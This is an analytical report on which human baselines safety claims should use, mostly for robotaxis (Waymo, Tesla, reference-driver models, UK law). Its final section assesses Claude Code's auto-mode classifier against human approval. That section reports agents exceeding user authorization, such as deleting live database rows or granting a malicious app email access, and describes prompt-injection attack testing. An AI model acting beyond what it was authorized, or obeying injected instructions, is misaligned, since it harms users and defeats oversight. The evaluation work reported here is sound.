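The IIHS figure of 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because it covers all crashes that people would report to the police, many of them minor, while Waymo's covers only crashes with injuries. When Teoh and colleagues looked at injury crashes alone, they found 81% fewer. Waymo's earliest study of this kind, at 7.1 million miles, showed the same pattern, with 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

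The agreement on injuries is partly a coincidence. Waymo's rate for its own cars is more than twice the IIHS rate (0.67 against 0.28) because Waymo counts every alleged injury. Its human benchmark is also about two and a half times as high (3.77 against 1.49), so the two differences nearly cancel out. The human benchmarks for injury crashes per million miles compare as follows in each city.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the correction for unreported crashes | Teoh and colleagues |
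|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The correction explains nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles but little of it in San Francisco, which has the highest human injury rate of the four cities in Waymo's data and the lowest in the IIHS data.

Geography is the most likely reason. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city. They also did not weight the benchmark by where the cars drove. They defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison that other researchers can easily reproduce, but using it probably explains why they found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. If the human rate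 for all police-reported crashes were too low by the same factor as the injury rate (about 3.6), the reduction in San Francisco would be 82% instead of 35%. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as the different years covered or the missing map coordinates in many Californian crash records.

In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% lower. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the hub reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

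The IIHS study is a useful independent check on how Waymo builds its benchmarks, but not on the underlying records, because both studies rely on crash reports and mileage that come from Waymo. Insurance claims are a separate source. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which the hub cites, covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers overall.

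All of these benchmarks are averages across human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. Researchers have also compared Waymo with stricter benchmarks based on attentive drivers and on people in newer cars.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. As with the aviation targets, after *N* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 3/*N* per mile.

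No driverless Waymo was in a fatal crash during the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate is therefore 3 per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million. The American death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's record was thus compatible with cars more than four times as deadly as the national average.

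Had there been no fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the bound would have fallen to 1.1, just below the 2022 national rate. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the benchmarks count crashes regardless of fault, so it belongs in the total. The hub's figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026, so at most three were fatal, unless there are others for which Waymo has not obtained the police report.

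| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

A single fatal crash is enough to lift the bound above the national rate of 1.34. But that rate is a poor baseline, because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways and country roads. The IIHS data, which allow a closer match, show that human drivers on non-freeway roads in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. With one fatal crash, Waymo's record would still show that its cars are safer than human drivers by this baseline, but with two it would fall just short.

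Serious injuries are frequent enough to give a clearer answer. At the benchmark rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or death, and it had three. The upper bound on the expected number, given three crashes, is 7.8, so the true reduction is probably at least 87%, allowing only for chance. This makes a reduction in deaths plausible but doesn't prove it, since the crashes that kill people may differ from those that injure them.

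Waymo has also used simulation to try to make up for the shortage of miles. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can only include crashes that people have already had, so it would miss any new kind of fatal mistake that a driverless car might make.

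### Companies that do not publish their miles

This comparison can't be made for most other robotaxi companies, because the federal rule requires them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes that people might have reported to the police for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox. Without the mileage, we can't tell from these counts which company is safer. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, a company that drives more miles, or in more complex places, has more opportunities to crash.

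Some partial figures exist for Cruise. California's regulator collected mileage for its driverless cars, about 750,000 miles, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used it to calculate a crash rate higher than Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

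*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. The mix shows what kinds of crashes a company's cars tend to have, but not how often they crash. For example, front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those in the human benchmark, even though Waymo's cars have about half as many of them per mile as people do. The share is high because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are even further below the human rates. If a company keeps its mileage private, outsiders can't tell whether a high share comes from fewer crashes of other types or more front-to-rear collisions.

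## Which driver a driverless car should have to beat

The human averages used as benchmarks for robotaxis include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. As TechSpot pointed out about the IIHS study, a robotaxi that beats such an average may not beat a sober, attentive driver. Researchers, critics and lawmakers have proposed stricter baselines, such as an attentive driver, the driver of a new car, and the "careful and competent" driver of British law.

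Defenders of the average-driver baseline reply that it describes the traffic robotaxis join. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls the human driver "the control group" and notes that distracted driving killed 3,208 of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024. The average driver would be the right comparison if robotaxis replaced a random sample of human driving, but they may mostly replace taxi rides, whose drivers are usually sober, or bus trips. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. By that estimate, a robotaxi five times as safe as the average driver would double the risk for someone who used to take the bus.

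Leaving drunk drivers out of the benchmark means removing their miles as well as their crashes. Suppose they cause 30% of injury crashes and drive 2% of the miles (invented figures). Without them, the human injury crash rate falls by 29%, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 75%. Excluding distracted drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles people drive while looking at their phones.

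### Simulating an attentive driver

Waymo's solution is to simulate the attentive driver. Its model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo acknowledges in *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) that no such person exists, since everybody gets tired or looks away sometimes. The simulation has four steps.

1. Researchers identify when another road user first does something surprising, such as drifting across the centre line, and when the danger has become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
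2. They calculate how long the driver takes to respond, using a formula fitted to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road: response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.
3. They simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever turns out best.
4. If the car still hits something, they estimate the chance of a serious injury from the details of the impact.

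If the intercept is 0.4 seconds and the slope is 0.8 (invented values), the driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond to a car that brakes abruptly (a ramp-up of 0.5 seconds) and 2 seconds to respond to one that drifts over gradually (a ramp-up of 2 seconds). The third step gives NIEON an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose a direction before knowing how it will turn out.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON and Waymo's software in 16 emergencies from the reconstructed Chandler crashes, all started by another driver. The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk as NIEON.

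The software did better than NIEON in all 16 cases but prevented only two more crashes. Waymo first published these figures in 2022, so they describe old software. They also leave out crashes that the software avoided before any emergency arose, for example by slowing to let an oncoming car turn left. Waymo says the software prevented more than half of the avoidable crashes this way. The comparison therefore measures only how each driver reacts in an emergency.

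Waymo also uses NIEON as an acceptance criterion before it starts driverless service in a new area. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios, so that good results with turning cars cannot offset bad results with cyclists.

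Waymo can make the test harder by lowering the intercept in NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, so that the model reacts faster. It uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be severely injured. This is sensible, but it means that the standard Waymo's cars have to beat is partly a policy decision made by Waymo.

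### Waymo's 2026 reference driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced Reference Driver (ReD), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how the person interprets the situation, chooses a manoeuvre and changes the manoeuvre if it isn't working.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an effort to minimize surprise. The simulated driver keeps predicting where the other vehicle might go, and assumes at first that it will obey the rules of the road. If the current plan begins to seem likely to end in a crash, surprise accumulates. Once the surprise passes a threshold, the simulated driver considers a limited number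 of new plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash against smaller drawbacks, such as leaving the lane or braking harshly.

In one simulation, the car in front brakes suddenly. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot from one pedal to the other. The driver's car begins to slow after 1.4 seconds.

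Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency and tested it on a third, in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those measured for people in a driving simulator. It also reproduced human failures. Most people in another simulator study crashed when an oncoming car headed straight for them, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. Allowing it to evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 52%.

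The research model's realism is useful to psychologists but makes it hard to use as a safety standard, because it imitates ordinary people, including their crashes, while Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver. Someone still has to decide how much better than ordinary the reference driver should be. The published tests also involve only one other vehicle at a time and no pedestrians. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can at least check how changing the settings affects the results.

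### The child in Santa Monica

A crash in January 2026 showed what a model of emergency reactions can miss. According to the federal accident investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

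Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting a pedestrian. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by these figures the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human-driven car would have.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, because drivers should expect children to run out between cars at school drop-off. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken another route. He also noted that young drivers have quicker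 reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

Some arithmetic supports him. Over a given distance, hard braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is 225, a Waymo that had approached at 15 mph and braked at the same point would probably have stopped before reaching the girl. The speed limit was 15 mph in the adjacent zone, which ended about 40 feet from the crash. A person with slower reactions would have had to drive even more slowly to stop in time.

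In Waymo's defence, its car was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and many human drivers would probably have been going faster. But NIEON can't be used to judge whether 17 mph was too fast, because it only models what happens once the child is visible. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious. NHTSA (2026) listed the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo says ReD can model a driver who anticipates such risks. If researchers can show that it slows down where careful people do, it would be a better baseline for cases like this one.

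### People in newer cars

A robotaxi is also a new car, and some of its advantage over the average driver may come from its equipment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this a "risk subsidy". Suppose people in ordinary cars have 10 crashes per million miles, and people in cars with automatic emergency braking have 8. A company adds self-driving software to the second kind of car, and the rate rises to 9. The company could truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, even though its software made the car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one driving-automation feature in which early adopters crashed an estimated 11% more with the feature on than with it off, though still much less than the American average.

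The 2024 study by Waymo and Swiss Re tested for this by adding a second baseline of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have crash-avoidance technology. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, and 88% and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Newer equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage in that study. Buyers of new cars may also differ in age, income and driving habits, so technology may not account for the whole difference between the two human groups.

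### How Tesla chooses its baselines

Newer cars matter much more in Tesla's comparisons. Most of Tesla's data are about driver assistance, which a person must supervise, so the crash record reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver.

Tesla's older quarterly reports compared crash rates with and without Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without, more than a sixfold difference. But people mostly use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, added that Tesla's customers tend to have newer cars and higher incomes than other drivers. It also said that Tesla had paused the reports for over a year and then edited its earlier figures.

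Tesla published a revised comparison in November 2025 for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the separation of highways from other roads a good start but criticized the baselines. The average American car in the comparison was more than 12 years old. The "Teslas without active safety features" were cars built before 2014, not new Teslas with the features switched off.

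The choice among these baselines makes a large difference. The table uses figures from February 2026, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The last column compares a hypothetical system that has one major collision per 4.4 million miles with each baseline.

| Human baseline | Miles per major collision | Invented system's advantage |
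|---|---|---|
| All American drivers | 660,000 | 85% fewer |
| Teslas without active safety, driven manually | 855,000 | 81% fewer |
| Teslas with active safety, driven manually | 2.2 million | 50% fewer |

Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct and statistically valid one, because the same equipment records both kinds of driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its safety studies, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety, and 71% to 90% fewer than in those without it. Even the closer comparison doesn't show whether people switch FSD off when driving gets difficult, which would count the riskiest miles as manual driving.

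Tesla executives have generally cited bigger numbers. Senator Markey's office published a letter in June 2026 questioning claims that FSD was "10x safer" than a human driver and had "85% less crashes". One objection was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but used a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed, for the American average. According to Electrek (2026), a Reuters investigation found that Tesla's choice of metric had inflated its advantage threefold, and 10 of 11 independent traffic-safety researchers criticized Tesla's report. If the same factor of three applies to the table, the corrected American average would be about one collision per 2 million miles, almost the same as for manually driven Teslas with active safety.

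Axios reported that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and concluded that Full Self-Driving (FSD) merited a 50% cut in insurance rates. Tesla's 2026 European comparison is also more closely matched than its earlier ones. According to zecar, it compares FSD with manual driving in the same countries, over the same period, with active safety features on in both. Outside researchers still need the underlying crash data to check the comparison.

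Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's own baseline, and that the ratio was even higher by NHTSA's. Tesla also first reported only property damage from a July 2025 crash in which a car hit an SUV while turning at 2 mph, then amended the report to add that a victim was hospitalized.

### The careful and competent driver in law

Britain has written a stricter human baseline into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. In preparing it, ministers must aim to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer overall than they would be without them. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

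These two aims can conflict. A driverless car could reduce total injuries by avoiding the crashes that drunk drivers cause, but still turn across traffic in ways that no careful driver would. Allowing such a car would serve the Act's second aim but go against its first.

International rules use similar language. The standard ISO 34502, quoted by Kusano and colleagues, gives as an example that a car should prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles clearer than UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping. Both take human driving as their baseline, but only the EU rules tie the criteria to the roads and conditions in which a particular system will operate.

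None of these phrases gives a crash rate. A regulator could apply them through a model such as NIEON or ReD, or through expert judgment of individual crashes. The two methods can disagree, as they did in the Santa Monica case. According to Waymo's model, its car did better than an attentive human would have, but Koopman thinks a careful human would have avoided the emergency.

### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

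Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate driverless cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the cars would have to be a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. With about 40,000 American road deaths a year, the first standard would allow 8,000 to 10,000 deaths and the second 400.

Waymo's results fall between the two. Its cars have between five and six times fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and roughly 19 times fewer crashes with serious injury or death. They have only about three times fewer police-reportable crashes by the IIHS count. Survey answers are also a weak guide to behavior, since few respondents in 2018 had ever ridden in a driverless car.

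People may demand such a large margin partly because they misjudge their own driving. Koopman points out in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that most drivers consider themselves better than average. Someone who believes they crash 40% less often than average will think a car that crashes 20% less often than average is a third more dangerous than their own driving. Most of these people can't be right about how much better they are, but the belief still affects which cars they will get into and which policies they will support.

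### Whether a lower average is enough

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers (the rule known as positive risk balance), but he considers this only a minimum. He expects the public to judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. His main example is the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. It made several mistakes that an inattentive person might have made. It then started moving again with the pedestrian trapped underneath, which he thinks no reasonable driver would have done. The company failed despite its claims of lower crash rates.

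Koopman and Widen argue that manufacturers should be held responsible for a computer driver's negligence by the same standard courts apply to human drivers, even if its fleet halves the number of deaths. Courts don't excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone, even if the driver has a perfect record or once saved a thousand lives.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to a Bloomberg article that listed mistakes people supposedly wouldn't make, such as driving into floodwater. It notes that people do this too, and argues that one must also count the crashes that people cause and robotaxis avoid. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people in a city, and robotaxis covering the same miles would injure 15, including five in crashes a careful person would have avoided. Banning the robotaxis would prevent those 15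 injuries but result in 100 others.

Koopman largely concedes this point about totals, writing in a reply to a reader that judging robotaxis incident by incident is not optimal "on a purely utilitarian basis" but is what society will demand. That is a prediction about public opinion, and even if it is correct, it does not show that a safer fleet should stay off the road.

A better reason to investigate individual crashes, even if only the total matters, is that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one strange mistake could be repeated in thousands of vehicles. A human driver's lapse is much weaker evidence about other drivers. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update or a large power cut could cause many severe crashes at once, which a good past average would not predict.

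A regulator can also do more than allow or ban a fleet. In the invented city, it could let the robotaxis operate because they injure 85 fewer people, and order the company to fix whatever caused the five avoidable injuries. The average driver is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether the fleet may operate, and the careful driver is a reasonable baseline for deciding what the company must fix. This approach is weaker when the company can't find the fault or when the fault could cause a catastrophe before anyone fixes it. In those cases the regulator may have to restrict the fleet despite its good average.

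A drop in total deaths is harder to defend when one group faces more danger. Koopman and Widen quote an example from researcher Noah Goodall in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The total falls by 900, but pedestrians face more danger from a technology that mostly benefits people in cars. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls. Applied strictly, this rule could block large improvements because of a tiny increase in risk for one group, so regulators would need to decide how small a group to consider and how much statistical uncertainty to allow.

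Waymo's record does not show such a transfer for pedestrians as a whole. Its study of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than the human benchmark. The evidence is more worrying for children getting on and off school buses. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped buses, and Koopman estimates that they may do so about ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision and that it is confident its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Such collisions are rare, so the number of illegal passes is probably a better early measure of the risk to these children than the number of injuries.

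## Comparing AI agents with employees and with human approval

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as running commands, editing files or answering email. Police log car crashes, but nobody keeps a similar record of human mistakes in this kind of work. Companies still claim that agents are safer or more dangerous than people. Security claims about agents use three comparisons.

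- Human approval. The agent proposes each action, and a person allows or rejects it.
- An employee. A person does the whole job without an agent.
- The unprotected agent. The same agent does the same job with its safeguards switched off.

Anthropic justified a safeguard in its coding agent, Claude Code, with one comparison in March 2026 and a different one in August.

### How auto mode became the default

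Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that these prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some developers turned the prompts off. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, replaces the human reviewer with a second AI model called the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous and that the user has not authorized. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

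Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* first compared auto mode with skipping all permission checks. It presented auto mode as less risky, but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorized, auto mode's classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called this result a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action.

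By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with human approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and concluded that it matched or beat manual review on every measure. This is consistent with the March statement, because an average user isn't a careful reviewer. But the case for auto mode now depended on how badly the average user reviews commands.

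### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

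| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a typical tester behind the classifier would catch only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that get past the classifier seem to be harder for people to catch too.

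Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may reflect who was still being tested, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

The sampling error is small, about two percentage points either way. The testers may also have behaved differently from developers at work, which is a bigger concern. They may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew it was an evaluation. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, the classifier's 89% would be based on just those 20, however many people saw them. The rate at which the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment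 is also unreported, and it matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Using clearly dangerous commands probably favored the classifier as well. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Developers know what they meant by a request, while the classifier has to infer it, and this advantage matters most when the request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which are much harder than ordinary use.

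### What approval rates and real sessions add

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in March. Anthropic believes that many of them are clicking reflexively, but the figure alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't take them to mean that users want the system to decide for them.

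Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was in each mode overall. If the monitoring had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented figures), serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode, at 72 per 100,000 sessions against 63. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

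### Comparing the agent with its unprotected self

The August announcement again used the unprotected agent as its baseline for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. With all safeguards off, the average success rate against those models was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with an automatic reviewer and 19.03% without one. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

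OpenAI's safeguard achieved more relative to its unprotected version, cutting the attack success rate by 69%. Anthropic's had very little room to reduce the rate, which was only 0.09% without safeguards. With safeguards, none of 720 attempts succeeded, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which is above the rate measured without them. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models are hard to hijack, but it doesn't show how much auto mode contributes.

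The classifier had more room for improvement against synthetic attacks that Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The baseline is the earlier version of the same classifier, and the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would likely do unprompted.

In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

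### Review as practiced, review as designed, or isolation

Anthropic compares auto mode with human review as people actually practice it, and auto mode easily beats the average reviewer. Two other baselines are much harder to beat. One is the reviewer that permission prompts are designed around, who reads each command and understands what it will do. The other is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a company can run the agent so that it can't reach anything valuable.

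Evidence about how people review agents' actions supports Anthropic's choice. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips every check, so users see no prompts. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other sessions and none in these, they catch about 10% overall.

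Auto mode also lets agents do more work without stopping, which gives them more chances to cause harm. But because the testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before more got through than under manual review. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit only about 25% more code changes.

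However, reviewers may do badly partly because companies give them bad prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, a format that gives less information than others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, usually because the user had allowed everything in advance, but in 31 cases because the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. A vendor that gives users too many unclear prompts lowers the baseline that its next product has to beat.

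People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The sessions were short and more than a third of the actions exceeded the user's request, so participants had less time to get bored and more reason to be suspicious.

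In another of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the actions first. It flagged all seven, but the people who made the final decisions approved 46% of them. Claude Code avoids part of this problem because its classifier blocks an action instead of just referring it to a person, and Claude then usually looks for a safer route.

Yan's results matter more now that auto mode has spread beyond programming. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans, but the data published in August cover only Claude Code. Where people approve emails and purchases rather than commands, the human baseline may be closer to 60% than to 14%. If the classifier also caught 89% there, it would still outperform people, but by a much smaller margin.

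Isolation limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't catch it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands a year, and each costs $10,000 if it runs freely and $100 if it runs in a sandbox (invented figures). If auto mode's classifier is the only safeguard, 11 commands get through and cost $110,000. With only the sandbox, all 100 run and cost $10,000. Using both costs $1,100. By this comparison, auto mode alone is the worst of the three options, even though it catches 89 of the 100 commands.

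Sandboxing is difficult for many tasks because they need network access or files outside the sandbox, and Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance. OpenAI combines sandboxing with automated review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewing agent decides in place of a human only when Codex asks to go outside its sandbox. *Running Codex safely* adds that OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own use of Codex and restricts network access.

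The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) advises developers to set fixed limits on what an agent can reach and not to rely on detection alone. It warns that approval prompts that people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Willison also prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. In August, a researcher reported successful attacks on Claude Code's auto mode in a small number of runs. Crosley argues in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that users should rely on isolation for protection.

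Review as practiced is a fair baseline for choosing a default setting, because it describes what most users would otherwise do. But it is a poor one for deciding whether an agent should have access to a live database, since the company could instead use a sandbox, assign a careful reviewer or refuse access. Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's changes to important production systems, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists manual approval as best for sensitive work. The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that manual review will work only if the reviewer sees few prompts.

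### Phishing tests on agents and on staff

Other security claims compare the agent with an employee who does the same job. Most involve phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks the recipient into revealing a password, opening a malicious link or handing over data.

SquareX, a browser security company, claims that agents have "dethroned employees as the weakest link", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of organizations have a new, unexpected 'employee' onboard*. Its evidence is a set of demonstrations, including one in which an agent that was supposed to register for a file-sharing tool gave a malicious app access to the user's email. But SquareX also said that, "optimistically", agents have the security awareness of an average employee, which would make them no worse than staff.

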